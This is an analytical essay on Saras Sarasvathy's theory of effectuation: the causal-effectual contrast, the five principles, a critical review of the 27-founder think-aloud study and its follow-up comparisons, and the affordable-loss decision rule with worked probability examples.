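# Effectuation: how expert entrepreneurs act without forecasts, and whether an advanced AI could do the same

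## What is effectuation, and what does it claim?

Effectuation is a theory of how experienced entrepreneurs decide what to do when nobody can forecast the result. Saras Sarasvathy, a business professor who previously ran businesses, introduced it in 2001. In her account, expert founders begin with what they already have, rather than choosing a goal and forecasting the market for it. They risk no more than they can afford to lose, and they let the people who commit money, time or orders to the venture help decide what it becomes. Educators now teach the method to founders and managers. In her short 2024 book *Effectuation*, Sarasvathy puts the number of research articles on it at more than 700.

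The theory grew out of Sarasvathy's own ventures. She founded or co-founded five businesses between 1980 and 1991. Glinska (2026), in *How Saras Sarasvathy Rewrote the Rules of Entrepreneurship*, a profile from the University of Virginia, reports that Sarasvathy's early setbacks left her with two questions. She wondered why schools did not teach entrepreneurship, so that founders had to repeat the same mistakes, and how the founders who survived those mistakes made decisions about an unpredictable future. She took both questions to Carnegie Mellon University, where Herbert Simon, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, advised her doctoral research. For that research, she asked accomplished founders to think aloud while making ten decisions about an imaginary start-up, and she noticed how little they trusted market research or any other forecast.

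Sarasvathy received her doctorate in 1998 (*Curriculum Vitae*, 2026) and published the theory three years later in the *Academy of Management Review*. In *Causation and Effectuation* (2001), she argued that economists and management scholars had taken the existence of firms and markets for granted. They could explain how a manager sets a price in an existing market, but they had no good account of how someone creates a new firm or market. According to Perry (2012), most researchers at the time assumed that founders rationally pursue a definite goal. Many business schools taught founding the same way.

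### Causal and effectual reasoning

A cook can make dinner by choosing a recipe and buying the ingredients it calls for, or by looking in the cupboards and working out what she could make with what is there. Sarasvathy calls the first approach causal reasoning, in which the cook takes one effect, the chosen dish, as given and selects among the means that could produce it. The second is effectual reasoning, in which the cook takes a set of means as given and selects among the effects they could produce.

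In the version Sarasvathy gave to Glinska, neighbours, guests and even strangers join the cook and bring their own ingredients, and the dinner becomes something nobody had planned. The corporate manager in the same comparison decides in advance to make Swedish meatballs and shops for the ingredients. The visitors matter to the theory because a founder who could use only her own resources would achieve little.

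Sarasvathy's 2001 paper applies the contrast to business with the example of an imaginary Indian restaurant, which the textbook *Effectual Entrepreneurship, Third Edition* calls "Curry in a Hurry". A founder who reasons causally starts by researching the restaurant trade in her city, then uses the research to choose a location and divide the market into segments. She picks the segments with the best estimated return and designs a restaurant to please them. Then she raises the money, assembles a team, and runs the marketing and daily operations. Each step depends on the one before. If the estimate of return is wrong, the design, the location and the loan are probably wrong too, and she finds out after she has spent the money.

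The founder who reasons effectually, a good Indian cook thinking of working for herself, decides what to do next based on who she is, what she knows and whom she knows. With little money, she might bring lunches to the offices where her friends work, or ask an existing restaurant to lend her a counter. She can do either without estimating the city's demand for Indian food. She may end up with a restaurant, a catering firm, a cookery school or a business that has nothing to do with food.

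Sarasvathy had a similar experience in Mumbai in the 1980s. She wanted to open a restaurant but lacked the funds, so she started a lunch delivery service because she could cook. Instead of advertising, she talked to her customers and each time asked for introductions to colleagues and other offices. The business did well until she hired somebody to make the deliveries. Orders then plummeted, because the customers had been paying for her conversation as well as her food. She probably would not have learned this from a survey about dishes and prices. Starting from her means did not prevent the surprise either, but it limited her losses.

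### The conditions for which Sarasvathy intends the theory

Sarasvathy intends effectual reasoning for problems that combine Knightian uncertainty, goal ambiguity and isotropy, not as a replacement for planning in general.

Knightian uncertainty takes its name from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated the risks that people can calculate from the uncertainties that they cannot. Sarasvathy explains the idea with three urns:

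- *Risk* is an urn that holds fifty green balls and fifty red ones. Nobody knows which ball will come out next, but the chance of green is one half, and a gambler can price a bet on it.
- *Uncertainty* is an urn that holds an unknown number of balls in an unknown number of colours. A player can still learn by drawing repeatedly and putting each ball back. If green comes up *k* times in *n* draws, *k*/*n* is an estimate of the chance of green, and it tends to improve as *n* grows.
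- *Knightian uncertainty* is an urn full of random objects, many of which are not balls at all. A shoe comes out, then a coin. More draws bring the player no closer to an estimate, because she cannot even list the kinds of thing that might come next.

An insurer with long records of house fires faces something like the urn with fifty balls of each colour. An online shop that tries two prices on its visitors is sampling from an urn with unknown colours. Lester Lave, an economist who sat on Sarasvathy's dissertation committee, gives an example of the urn of random objects in his foreword to her book *Effectuation* (2008). Someone considering starting the first overnight parcel service cannot know how many customers there will be or what they would pay, and Lave writes that asking them what they would like is of little use.

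The weak point of the urn picture is that a founder has to judge for herself which urn a real market resembles. Demand for a new service may be unknowable, or it may just be expensive to estimate. Sarasvathy accepts that forecasts help with risk, and that they also help with ordinary uncertainty if founders run the experiments needed to make them. She also accepts that expert founders sometimes treat a situation as unpredictable when it is not. She argues that they do this on purpose, because they consider the opposite mistake worse. The scope of the theory therefore depends on a judgement that the founder can get wrong.

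Goal ambiguity, an idea Sarasvathy takes from the organisation theorist James March, means that the founder does not know exactly what she wants. She may hope for independence, a decent income and useful work, but these hopes do not determine what she should sell or how large a firm she should build. This is a separate problem for the causal method from Knightian uncertainty. To choose the project with the best expected return, she must be able to rank the possible outcomes. If she cannot rank them, she cannot choose this way even with a perfect forecast.

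Isotropy, a term that Sarasvathy borrows from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is the condition of not knowing which information is relevant. Fodor was writing about science, where any fact may turn out to bear on any other, so that botany could constrain astronomy if somebody saw the connection. Founders likewise don't know which customers' remarks, competitors' moves and technical details will matter. In her second venture in Mumbai, for example, Sarasvathy and a partner built an automatic controller for the water pumps in apartment buildings. The early installations worked well enough for her to start talking to investors, but the design missed a critical step in the way the pumps operated, and the equipment burned out in all the buildings. The missing fact was presumably available, but she and her partner did not know that they needed to look for it.

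Sarasvathy sums up the resulting difference in her 2008 book: "Causal problems are problems of decision; effectual problems are problems of design." A problem of decision involves choosing among existing options, while a problem of design requires somebody to create the options first.

### The five principles

Sarasvathy drew five rules of thumb from the recordings of expert founders, and she and her colleagues later gave them nicknames for teaching. Each rule gives the founder a reason to act that does not depend on a forecast.

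- *Bird in hand.* Start with the means you have and ask what you could do with them. A clear goal or a predicted opportunity is not necessary.
- *Affordable loss.* Put in no more than you can afford, and are willing, to lose. Do not rank projects by their expected return.
- *Crazy quilt.* Work with anyone who commits something of real value to the venture, and let these partners select themselves. The name refers to a patchwork that the maker sews from whatever scraps come to hand.
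- *Lemonade.* Use surprises, including bad ones, as material for the next step. The name comes from the saying about what to do when life gives you lemons.
- *Pilot in the plane.* Treat the future as something that people make by what they do, and work on the parts of it that you and your partners can control.

Most accounts of the process begin with the bird-in-hand principle. *What are the practices of Expert Entrepreneurs?*, a guide for practitioners, sorts a founder's means into three groups. "Who I am" covers her traits, tastes and abilities. "What I know" covers her education, training, expertise and experience. "Whom I know" covers her social and professional networks. Money is not a separate group, so a founder with no capital still has means to start with. She takes stock of her means, thinks of things she could do with them, and starts small, using the means closest to hand and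 planning little.

The ideas that come out of this are usually ordinary, which Sarasvathy considers acceptable. In *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments* (2024), she tells founders not to wait for a brilliant idea that could grow very large. A founder can control whether she starts on an idea this week but not how large it eventually becomes.

A sceptic may object that the principle still relies on forecasting, because seeing an umbrella as a means involves predicting that it will keep off the rain. Sarasvathy answers that people who are asked what an umbrella is for also suggest using it as a walking stick, a basket, a weapon or a work of art, and that an insurer, a bank and a golfer's brand have used it as an emblem. Owning a thing does not tie its owner to one predicted use. This answer is sound as far as it goes, but some expectation remains, since somebody who leans on an umbrella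 still expects it to bear her weight. The founder can do without a forecast of the market, which would require knowing much more.

Sarasvathy sees the bird-in-hand principle in the early history of Viaweb, a company that made software for online shops. Its co-founder Paul Graham had first tried to put art galleries online, but the galleries did not want to be there. He and his partners realised that they could turn their gallery software into software for shops by adding a shopping cart, so they reused it. Sarasvathy notes that Graham also had a forecast, because the press was full of talk about e-commerce, but it was premature, since most merchants did not yet want to sell online. Founders mix the two kinds of reasoning, and any company's history will show some means its founders started with, so a single case like this can illustrate the principle but is poor evidence for it.

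### What the theory does not claim

In *Lean Hypotheses and Effectual Commitments*, Sarasvathy writes that because the theory of effectuation comes from a study of experts, it does not claim that all entrepreneurs are effectual, that successful entrepreneurs are effectual, or that acting effectually makes a venture succeed. Popular summaries, however, often present it as a recipe for success. Sarasvathy's caution is right, because interviews with a selected group of accomplished founders can show how they reason, but not how many other founders reasoned the same way and failed.

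She does make three narrower claims about results. When an effectual venture succeeds, it is more likely to have produced something new. When it fails, the failure costs less. And a founder willing to start more than one venture is more likely to succeed eventually, even though each venture's chance of success stays the same.

The claim about cheaper failure follows almost directly from the affordable-loss rule, provided that founders keep to it. The claim about repeated attempts rests on arithmetic. Suppose that each venture has a one in ten chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. A founder who can afford one attempt succeeds with probability 0.10, while one who can afford five succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. This advantage depends on small stakes not weakening the ventures. If a lack of money cut each venture's chance to one in fifty, five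 attempts would give 1 − 0.98⁵, or slightly under 0.10, and the founder would have gained nothing by spreading her money. Whether small stakes have that effect is an empirical question that cannot be settled from the theory alone.

Effectuation is also more specific than improvisation, though people confuse the two. In her prize lecture, *Questions worth asking for futures worth making*, Sarasvathy (2023) distinguishes it from bootstrapping, trial and error, and gut feeling. She proposes testing for it by how much a person relies on predictive information at each step. Starting from one's means is not enough to pass this test. A baker who opens a shop because she can bake, but borrows against her house because of a sales projection, is still relying on a forecast.

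Scholars still dispute what kind of theory effectuation is. In 2015, three management scholars, Arend, Sarooghi and Burkemper, judged it against general criteria for good theory and concluded that it fell short. *Response to Arend, Sarooghi, and Burkemper (2015)* (2016) describes their article as a positivist critique of a pragmatist theory. A positivist here asks whether a theory's predictions survive testing, while a pragmatist asks whether the theory helps people to act. Sarasvathy had already leaned towards pragmatism in her 2008 book, which presented her business cases as illustrations of what could be, not as proof of what is. That defence is fair for the cases, but the theory also makes claims that researchers can test. If effectuation helps people to act, founders who use it should do better in some respect than founders who do not. Researchers can also test the claim on which the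 rest of the theory depends, that expert entrepreneurs rely less on forecasts than other people do.

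## Do expert entrepreneurs really reason this way?

The main evidence that expert entrepreneurs avoid forecasts comes from 27 founders in the United States whom Sarasvathy recorded in the 1990s for her doctoral research. She and her colleagues later compared these recordings with new ones from MBA students and corporate executives, and found that the founders reasoned very differently from both groups. But all three studies rely on the same 27 men, so anything unusual about them affects all three.

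### The 27 founders

Sarasvathy borrowed her method, the think-aloud protocol, from cognitive science, where Herbert Simon and others had used it to study experts. Participants say what they are thinking while they work on a problem, and the researcher codes the transcript. The method is useful because people who explain a past decision tend to turn it into a good story, and a record of what they chose does not show how they reasoned.

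Sarasvathy counted people as experts if they had founded at least one company, alone or in a team, worked full-time as a founder for at least ten years, and taken at least one company public. She took her candidates from two lists of successful founders, one by the venture capitalist David Silver and one of national award winners by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. She removed the founders of private companies and wrote to the remaining 245 people. Forty-five agreed to take part, 26 declined, 119 did not answer, and 55 letters came back undelivered.

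She recorded 30 of the 45 and kept the other 15 for a follow-up study, because the answers had begun to repeat by about the twentieth session. She then excluded three people. Two found the task too difficult, one because of his age and the other because of language problems, and the third insisted on reading all the problems before he answered any. The remaining 27 had started an average of 7.3 ventures each. Their companies sold products ranging from teddy bears to steel and had annual sales between $200 million and $6.5 billion.

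Each founder worked through a 17-page problem set with ten decisions about an imaginary product, a computer game called Venturing in which players start and run a simulated company. Sarasvathy chose this product because the founders came from unrelated industries and entrepreneurship was the only subject they all knew. In the first problem, the founders identified potential customers and competitors, said what they would want to know about them and how they would find out, and assessed how far the company could grow. In the second, they received market research and chose a market segment, a price and a sales channel.

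One founder's answers illustrate the reasoning that Sarasvathy calls effectual. He had recently published a book, so he chose its readers as his first customers and planned to start by talking to his publisher. When asked about growth, he doubted the company could ever be very large. Then he thought of a version of the game for people who wanted promotion in a big company, and others for students, negotiators and salespeople. He ended up defining the market as any organisation that needs to learn technical skills, and by then he could imagine a company of several hundred million dollars. Sarasvathy counted 18 different markets that the 27 founders reached from the same game.

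### Counting effectual remarks

For her main count, Sarasvathy used only the answers to the question about how the founder would research the market. She divided these answers into 235 remarks, each making a single point. She and a cognitive scientist from outside the study then independently sorted the remarks into three categories:

- *Analysis* covered surveys, hired market researchers and other ways of measuring the market. It received 24 remarks, or 10%.
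- *Testing* covered test marketing and other ways of learning from repeated trials. It received 35 remarks, or 15%.
- *Effectuation* covered disbelief in market research, selling before doing any research, looking for partners first, and getting a feel for the market by talking to people. It received 176 remarks, or 75%.

The two coders disagreed on only 22 remarks. Sarasvathy also ranked the three categories for each founder, ignoring how many remarks he had made, to check whether a few talkative founders had produced the result. Effectuation still ranked well ahead of the other two categories.

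The count clearly shows that most of these founders disliked formal market research. It is weaker evidence that they reasoned effectually, because Sarasvathy noticed the distrust of market research while listening to the early recordings and created the effectuation category for everything that did not fit the other two. That category therefore includes gut feeling, which she has since distinguished from effectuation.

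The boundary between effectuation and testing is also unclear. One founder said he would start selling before he had a product, to learn what obstacles he would meet and which prices worked best. All his remarks were coded as effectual, but trying out prices on customers is also a test. Coding remarks like this as testing would reduce the majority for effectuation.

Published summaries of the result also differ. Sarasvathy's *Effectual Reasoning in Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reports that over 63% of the subjects used effectuation more than 75% of the time. In her 2008 book, the numbers are nearly swapped: for 74% of the subjects, more than 63% of remarks were effectual. The book's founder-by-founder counts fit the book's version better. Effectual remarks exceed 75% of the total for 13 of the 27 founders (48%) and reach about 63% for 20 of them (74%). However, those counts cover only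 the question about market research, and the paper's figure may be based on more of the recordings.

*Effectual entrepreneurial expertise* (Sarasvathy, Dew and colleagues, 2007) gives another figure, reporting that 89% of the experts used effectuation more often than causal reasoning. In the book's counts, 24 of the 27 founders (89%) made more effectual remarks than analytical ones, but only 21 (78%) made more effectual remarks than analytical and testing remarks combined. About half the founders or more were strongly effectual on any of these counts, but "nearly all" holds only if testing does not count as a way of predicting.

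Sarasvathy also compared the founders' decisions in the second problem with what a causal reasoner should have chosen. A causal reasoner would pick the segment with the highest expected return, which was adults over 25, set a price between $100 and $150, and then look for a channel to reach them. Only seven founders chose that segment, and only four chose that price range. Thirteen named no segment and let the choice depend on the channel or the partner.

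Their choice of channel is less informative. Twelve founders chose the internet, which Sarasvathy had predicted because it was the cheapest option. But the founders had an imaginary budget of about $30,000. In the problem set, selling online cost $20,000 upfront, a mail-order campaign could cost $50,000, and selling through shops cost at least $500,000. Someone with that budget might well have chosen the internet even if they trusted the forecasts.

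### The comparison with MBA students

The founding study had no control group, so it could not show whether other people would have answered differently. Dew, Read and colleagues therefore gave the same two problems to 37 MBA students in *Effectual versus predictive logics in entrepreneurial decision-making* (2009). The students had spent an average of 11 years in large organisations, and 87% had never founded a firm. Someone who did not know the hypotheses coded every transcript.

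The table lists the totals for five of the measures. Its last column shows how large each difference is, measured as the share of the variation among all 64 people that is associated with being a founder or a student. This share is *F*/(*F* + 62), calculated from the *F* statistics that Dew and colleagues report.

| Measure | 27 founders | 37 students | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns about money or costs | 108 | 27 | 40% |
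| Remarks about building the business as a whole | 123 | 5 | 39% |
| Distinct potential markets | 28 | 12 | 19% |
| Partnerships proposed | 21 | 5 | 18% |
| Appeals to gut feeling or intuition | 9 | 6 | 2% |

These differences are large, apart from the last one. The founders also drew more on personal experience, which accounts for 25% of the variation. They talked more, which would raise any count of remarks, but the difference in total words accounts for only 11%, so talkativeness alone probably does not explain why the average founder mentioned money or costs about five times as often as the average student.

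The founders were also more sceptical of the market research than the students, though less uniformly than popular accounts suggest. Dew and colleagues' results table lists 14 founders and 3 students who did not accept the numbers, while their text gives 15 and 2. Either way, nearly half of the expert founders accepted the figures.

Dew and colleagues then combined the measures into a single "framing score", on which the founders and students formed two clearly separate groups. The score adds little to the individual results, because they built it from the items on which the groups had already differed and gave a point for each answer that resembled the founders'. The groups were therefore bound to separate to some extent.

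Some measures also depend on interpretation. Dew and colleagues took the students' choice of more market segments as a sign that they were seeking higher expected returns, but a cautious seller might choose several segments to spread her risk. The study did not test the lemonade principle, which is about using surprises, because its problems contained none.

### Experience, age or schooling?

The founders and students differed in much more than their experience of starting companies. The founders were born in 1943 on average and the students in 1970, and Dew and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out age as an explanation. Judging by the students' ages and birth years, their sessions also took place around 2005, at least seven years after the founders' sessions, and the prospect of selling a computer game online had changed a good deal by then. In a 2009 commentary on the comparison,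 Robert Baron, a psychologist who studies entrepreneurs, urged caution about concluding that experience of starting ventures changes how entrepreneurs think.

Schooling may matter even more than age. MBA courses teach students to reason causally about markets, and the second problem encourages this by supplying market segments and survey results. Dew and colleagues suspect that this training, as well as inexperience, produced the sharp contrast. If they are right, the contrast reflects business schooling as much as founders' expertise, and beginners without an MBA might reason more like the experts.

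Dew and colleagues considered recruiting such beginners but decided against it, because people who did not know terms such as "segment" and "channel" might have misunderstood the questions. That concern is reasonable, but the study therefore lacks the group that would have helped most to separate the effects of experience from those of schooling.

An unpublished 2003 dissertation by Chuck Allen, which Sarasvathy describes in her book, partly fills this gap. Allen gave the same two problems to MBA students with varying entrepreneurial experience and found that effectual reasoning rose strongly with experience. Because his subjects had similar schooling, the result favours experience as the explanation. But it could also mean that people who already reason this way are more likely to start companies.

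Comparing averages can also hide differences within each group. *The Fine Science* (2017), a review essay on Sarasvathy's book and one other, raises this concern about research that compares entrepreneurs with non-entrepreneurs, and it applies to the 27 founders too. All the remarks seven of them made about market research were effectual, while for four others a quarter or less were. All 27 were successful, so strongly effectual reasoning was evidently not necessary for success.

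### The comparison with corporate executives

In *Microfoundations for New Market Creation*, Dew, Read and colleagues (2018) tested whether general business experience could explain the founders' answers. They gave the problems to 34 executives with an average of 14.8 years' experience in large organisations. Most (85%) had never been part of a start-up. If long business experience were enough to make people effectual, the executives should have answered like the founders.

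The executives usually began by asking how large the market was. If it seemed too small, they looked for another, and once they had found a large one, they concentrated on winning a share of it. On average, each executive based decisions on market size or market share 1.85 times, compared with 0.41 times for each founder. Twenty-six of the 34 executives chose a sales channel to suit a segment they had already selected, compared with seven of the 27 founders. Thirteen founders and three executives started from their own skills, knowledge or contacts. Fifteen founders and eight executives mentioned partnerships.

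The difference in new markets was smaller. The founders thought of 28 distinct markets in total and the executives 19. The averages per person were 2.37 and 1.59, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). Most founders were willing to use the segments offered in the problem set as well as invent their own. Of the 27 founders, 22 chose at least one of the offered segments, as did almost all the executives.

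These results make general business experience an unlikely explanation. They also reduce the problem of age a little, because the founders, who averaged 55, were 14 years older than the executives but about 20 years older than the students. But managers at large companies have good reasons to care about size, since a new product that earns a few million dollars may transform a start-up and make no visible difference to a multinational. Dew and colleagues therefore conclude that executives and entrepreneurs each do what they have learned to do well, without claiming that either approach is better.

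Effectual reasoning may not be special to founders either. Sarasvathy cites an interview study of managers who had led unusually strong growth inside established companies. Unlike managers in general, they sought control without prediction in much the same way as the expert entrepreneurs. People who build new lines of business may therefore tend to reason this way, whether or not they founded the company.

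The 2018 study is also only a partial replication. Dew and colleagues studied new executives but did not record a second group of expert founders, which would be needed to show whether the original 27 were typical.

### From an imaginary venture to a real one

The recordings show how founders talked about one imaginary product, Venturing, which had no established market. The theory expects effectual reasoning in such cases, but experts may reason differently about other tasks. Sarasvathy reports that Veronica Gustafsson gave 55 people tasks that called for intuition, analysis or something in between. Entrepreneurs with at least seven years' experience adjusted their approach to the task, while those with one or two years did not. An expert who ignores market research for Venturing might therefore study it closely before opening another branch of an established shop.

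Talking about a decision also differs from making it. SSES's *Stop Asking Entrepreneurs*, a summary of a study that uses decision tests, argues that asking entrepreneurs how they think usually produces stories instead of evidence. The criticism applies less to Sarasvathy's recordings than to ordinary interviews, because her subjects were solving problems as they spoke. All of them called the problems realistic, and 18 said the problems reminded them of their own experience. Still, nobody could lose money on Venturing, and a founder who said he would telephone potential partners did not risk being refused. The founders may have been bolder, or more dismissive of research, than they would be with their own savings at stake.

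### The missing founders who failed

Sarasvathy chose the founders from lists of successful people, so her sample contains nobody who reasoned the same way and never succeeded. How much this matters depends on how common effectual reasoning is among founders in general.

Suppose that a fraction *q* of all founders are effectual and the rest are causal, and that each founder's way of reasoning stays the same. Let *s*ₑ be the chance that an effectual founder takes a company public and *s*𝒸 the same chance for a causal founder. Among those who succeed, the ratio of effectual to causal founders is then

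*q*/(1 − *q*) × *s*ₑ/*s*𝒸.

In Sarasvathy's sample, this ratio is about 8 if we use the 89% figure (24 founders against 3). If half of all founders are effectual, then effectual founders are eight times as likely to succeed as the others. If eight in nine are effectual, both groups are equally likely to succeed, and if the share is higher still, effectual founders are less likely to succeed. We can't tell from the recordings which of these is true, because they contain no information about *q*, the share of all founders who are effectual.

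Sarasvathy considered including a control group of unsuccessful entrepreneurs but decided against it. She argued that expertise is not the same as success, since expert founders sometimes fail and beginners sometimes do very well, and that sorting founders into successes and failures is risky because many have been both. She therefore designed the study to find out whether expert founders had anything in common, and drew no conclusion from it about performance. Omitting the control group suits that limited aim, but she used success to decide who counted as an expert, so the study still cannot show whether unsuccessful founders reason the same way.

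It is also unclear whether the founders reasoned this way before they succeeded. Sarasvathy recorded them when they already had money, reputations and contacts. Starting from one's means is easier for somebody who already knows a publisher than for somebody with no contacts in the business. Some of the 27 may have planned carefully in their first venture and planned less once mistakes were less likely to ruin them.

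The sample also contained no women. Sarasvathy defends it as representative because women made up less than 0.5 per cent of the people who met her criteria. That is a fair defence of her sampling, but it also shows how narrow the criteria were. The results come from men who took American companies public in the second half of the twentieth century, and applying the findings to other founders requires further evidence.

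### Is founding a skill?

Calling these founders experts assumes that entrepreneurship is a skill. The economist Kenneth Arrow doubted this. Sarasvathy reports that he proposed, as a null hypothesis, that no set of personal characteristics separates founders who succeed from those who fail. If he was right, the 27 founders might share a way of reasoning that has nothing to do with their success.

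In chess, skill is easy to show because strong players keep winning. According to *Entrepreneurial expertise and the use of control* (2017), expertise rests on recognising patterns, and chess masters do this so quickly that they can play well with only a few minutes for the whole game. They learn these patterns from many games with clear results. A founder who starts seven companies in twenty years gets far less practice, and each result may depend on interest rates, competitors and luck as well as on her decisions.

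Dew and colleagues themselves define an expert as someone with reliably superior performance, and note that years of experience predict performance poorly. Taking one company public does not meet that standard. If each venture had a 5% chance of going public by luck alone, a founder who started seven would have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of taking at least one public. The lists Sarasvathy used were more selective than this, but a persistent founder of ordinary ability could still have appeared on them.

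Repeat founders offer a better test, because luck in one venture should not carry over to the next. In *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (2010), Gompers and colleagues studied founders with venture capital backing and counted a venture as a success if it went public. Founders who had already succeeded had about a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with about 20% for first-time founders and for those who had failed before. This is evidence that success is not pure luck. It also suggests that founders learn less than one might hope from starting a company that doesn't succeed.

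The successful founders' advantage may not be effectual skill. Gompers and colleagues found that it came partly from choosing the right industry at the right time, which looks more like good forecasting than like acting without forecasts. They also suggest that suppliers and customers commit more readily to founders who have succeeded before, which would help a well-known founder even if her first success had been lucky. This explanation is closer to effectuation, because other people's commitments are part of the cause, but it also means that the method may work better for founders who are already well known than for beginners who copy them.

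## How does affordable-loss reasoning work?

A beginner may lack the reputation and contacts of Sarasvathy's 27 founders, but she can still decide how much to risk on a venture. The affordable-loss rule starts with that decision and leaves aside what the venture might earn. *The Affordable Loss Principle* (Sarasvathy, 2006) gives the example of an employee thinking of leaving a well-paid job to start a firm. If he reasons causally, he estimates that the firm needs $2 million and will break even in two years. He has $250,000, so he must raise $1.75 million before he can begin. If he reasons effectually, he decides that he can spend his $250,000 and two years on the attempt, and that in the worst case he will lose the money and look for another job. He then designs a firm that he can start with what he has, though he may still raise the $1.75 million later.

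### The rule as a procedure

Dew, Sarasvathy and colleagues (2009), in *Affordable Loss*, reduce the rule to four steps for the classroom and separately discuss a commitment to stop. Together these make a procedure of five steps:

1. List what you could put at risk. This includes savings and windfalls, but also time and reputation.
2. Set a limit for this project. Dew and colleagues suggest half of what you can afford, which leaves enough for a second attempt.
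3. Choose a project, or a next step, that fits within the limit and would be worth doing even if you lost everything you put in.
4. Look for ways to spend less, and try to bring the cash cost close to zero.
5. Stop when you reach the limit.

Let *A* be the most a founder can afford to lose, *B* the most she is willing to lose on this project (no more than *A*), and *L* the most she could lose on it. She may go ahead if *L* ≤ *B* and she would still consider the attempt worthwhile after losing *L*. This condition does not include the chance of success or the size of the gain. She needs separate limits for money, time and reputation because they have no common unit.

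The third step matters as much as the limit on losses. A lottery ticket is affordable, but few people would say a losing ticket was worth buying. A founder who learns a trade or works on a problem she cares about gains something even if the venture fails.

### What people count as losable

A founder sets her limit by judging what she can afford to lose and what she is willing to lose on a particular venture. Dew and colleagues explain the first judgement using mental accounting, the economist Richard Thaler's term for the way people sort their money into separate compartments. Most people treat a dollar in a pension differently from a dollar in a holiday fund, though both buy the same things. Many would never risk the pension, the house or the children's college fund on a business, even if refusing left them with too little to start one.

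People tend to put windfalls into the compartment they feel free to gamble with. Fred Smith, for example, started FedEx with a $2 million inheritance and another $2 million from his sister's. Researchers have found that people who inherit money are more likely to start businesses. The usual explanation is that heirs previously lacked the cash, but Dew and colleagues suggest that heirs find inherited money easier to risk than savings. To separate the two explanations, they propose giving two groups the same sum, one as a windfall and the other as savings from earnings, and comparing how much each group stakes on entering a market.

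Dew and colleagues expect people to risk more when payment feels remote from the decision to spend, as it does with a credit card or a family loan that has no repayment date. They also expect people to risk time more readily than money, because the value of time is vague and nobody can save an unused hour for later.

This may correctly describe how people set a limit, but it is a poor guide to what the limit should be. A founder who borrows $20,000 on a credit card owes $20,000 if the venture fails, even if the borrowing felt painless. Yet the classroom version tells students to include money in such loosely connected accounts in what they can afford to lose. A founder would be safer asking what she would own and owe if the venture closed tomorrow.

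### Keeping to the limit

The second judgement, willingness, depends on the venture and on the founder's reasons for wanting it. Sarasvathy illustrates it with Tom Fatjo, a Houston accountant whose neighbours challenged him to solve their rubbish-collection problem. In 1970 he borrowed $7,000 for a truck, and for more than a year he collected rubbish from four in the morning before going to his office job. He later left accounting and built the waste company Browning Ferris. In his memoir he describes lying awake one night, close to panic, until he remembered his commitment to succeed "whatever it takes".

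Sarasvathy thinks Fatjo's decision embodies the affordable-loss rule, because he faced the worst case and went ahead anyway. His cheap, part-time start does fit the rule, but his vow to do whatever it takes doesn't, since it sets no limit on what he could lose. Dew and colleagues write that such intensity can lead to financial ruin unless the founder has committed in advance to a maximum loss.

They also predict that founders who use the rule will be less prone to escalation of commitment, the tendency of people to put more money into a failing project because they have already spent money on it. But a limit may be hard to keep. Sarasvathy notes in her prize lecture that people tend to avoid risks when they stand to gain but accept them when they face losses. A founder who has lost $90,000 of a $100,000 limit may therefore be tempted to gamble further to recover the money.

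Dew and colleagues rely on guilt and shame to hold founders to their promises. They also allow a weaker promise, to reconsider seriously at the limit instead of quitting. This lets a founder continue a venture that has just begun to work, but it also gives her a chance to talk herself into continuing one that hasn't.

### Martina's theory and the experiments

Martina (2020), in *Toward a theory of affordable loss*, arranged these ideas into a sequence after studying seven ventures on the Caribbean island of Curaçao. An entrepreneur facing an uncertain investment first asks which ventures she could build with what she has, and then whether she wants to build this one. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, connects the two questions. In Martina's theory, people judge a result against what they already have, so they need no expected return. In other theories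 of investment, they may judge it against what they hoped to earn.

Entrepreneurs can also add to what they have. One founder was building a mailbox that sent notifications by text message or email. His uncle, a carpenter, supplied wood and helped make the box, and the founder turned two leftover cables into sensors he could not afford to buy. Emotions affect how entrepreneurs answer the second question. The founder of a security company had heard that people were willing to invest but never approached them because, he said, he had practically shut down emotionally at the time.

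Martina chose founders who had already used affordable loss, and no independent researcher coded the interviews. The study therefore offers a plausible account of how the rule works for people who use it, but it does not show how common such people are or whether loss aversion links the two stages.

*Risk Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (2017) compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees in a study of more than 2,000 people. The entrepreneurs described themselves as less averse to risk than the others. But when the researchers measured attitudes using real incentives, the entrepreneurs were less averse to losses and did not differ in their attitude to risk or ambiguity. This fits Martina's sequence, because someone who minds losses less should commit more of what she can afford. It does not show that the entrepreneurs set limits or kept to them.

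*Missing the boat* (2017) separated the size of a possible gain or loss from its likelihood. People's choices were influenced by how risky they thought the ventures were when the ventures differed in the size of the gain or loss, and by their general willingness to take risks when the ventures differed in likelihood. People may therefore be able to consider the size of a loss on its own, as the affordable-loss rule requires. But a founder who followed the rule strictly would also ignore the likelihood of the loss, which these subjects apparently did not do.

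Sarasvathy, Simon and Lave found in 1998 that bankers chose projects with high predicted returns and trusted analysis to control the losses. Entrepreneurs chose projects with lower predicted risk and return, then thought of more ways to raise the return. The entrepreneurs' approach resembles the affordable-loss rule because they limited the risk before working on the return, but they still used predictions to choose the project.

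### How the rule differs from other decision rules

The table compares affordable loss with four other ways of deciding what to stake. In the Kelly rule, *p* is the chance of winning, *q* = 1 − *p* is the chance of losing, and *b* is the gain on each dollar staked.

| Rule | What the founder does | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Chooses the option with the highest average result | Every outcome, with its value and probability |
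| Real options | Invests in stages and continues while the prospects justify the next cost | The costs, values and probabilities at each stage |
| Maximin | Chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome | The worst outcome of each option |
| Kelly rule | Stakes the fraction *p* − *q*/*b* of her wealth | *p*, *b* and her total wealth |
| Affordable loss | Takes any worthwhile project that fits within her limit | The most the project could cost, and what she can and will lose |

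Sarasvathy writes the expected-value condition for leaving a job as *pR* − *qI* > *S*, where *p* and *q* are the chances of success and failure, *R* is the gain if the venture succeeds, *I* is the investment lost if it fails, and *S* is the present value of income from the job. Suppose a founder with no job to give up is considering a $100,000 investment with a 20% chance of success. She should go ahead if 0.2*R* is more than 0.8 × $100,000, so the gain must exceed $400,000. If her true chance is 10%, the gain must exceed $900,000. In a new market she may be unable to tell a 10% chance from a 20% one, and her decision could depend on the difference.

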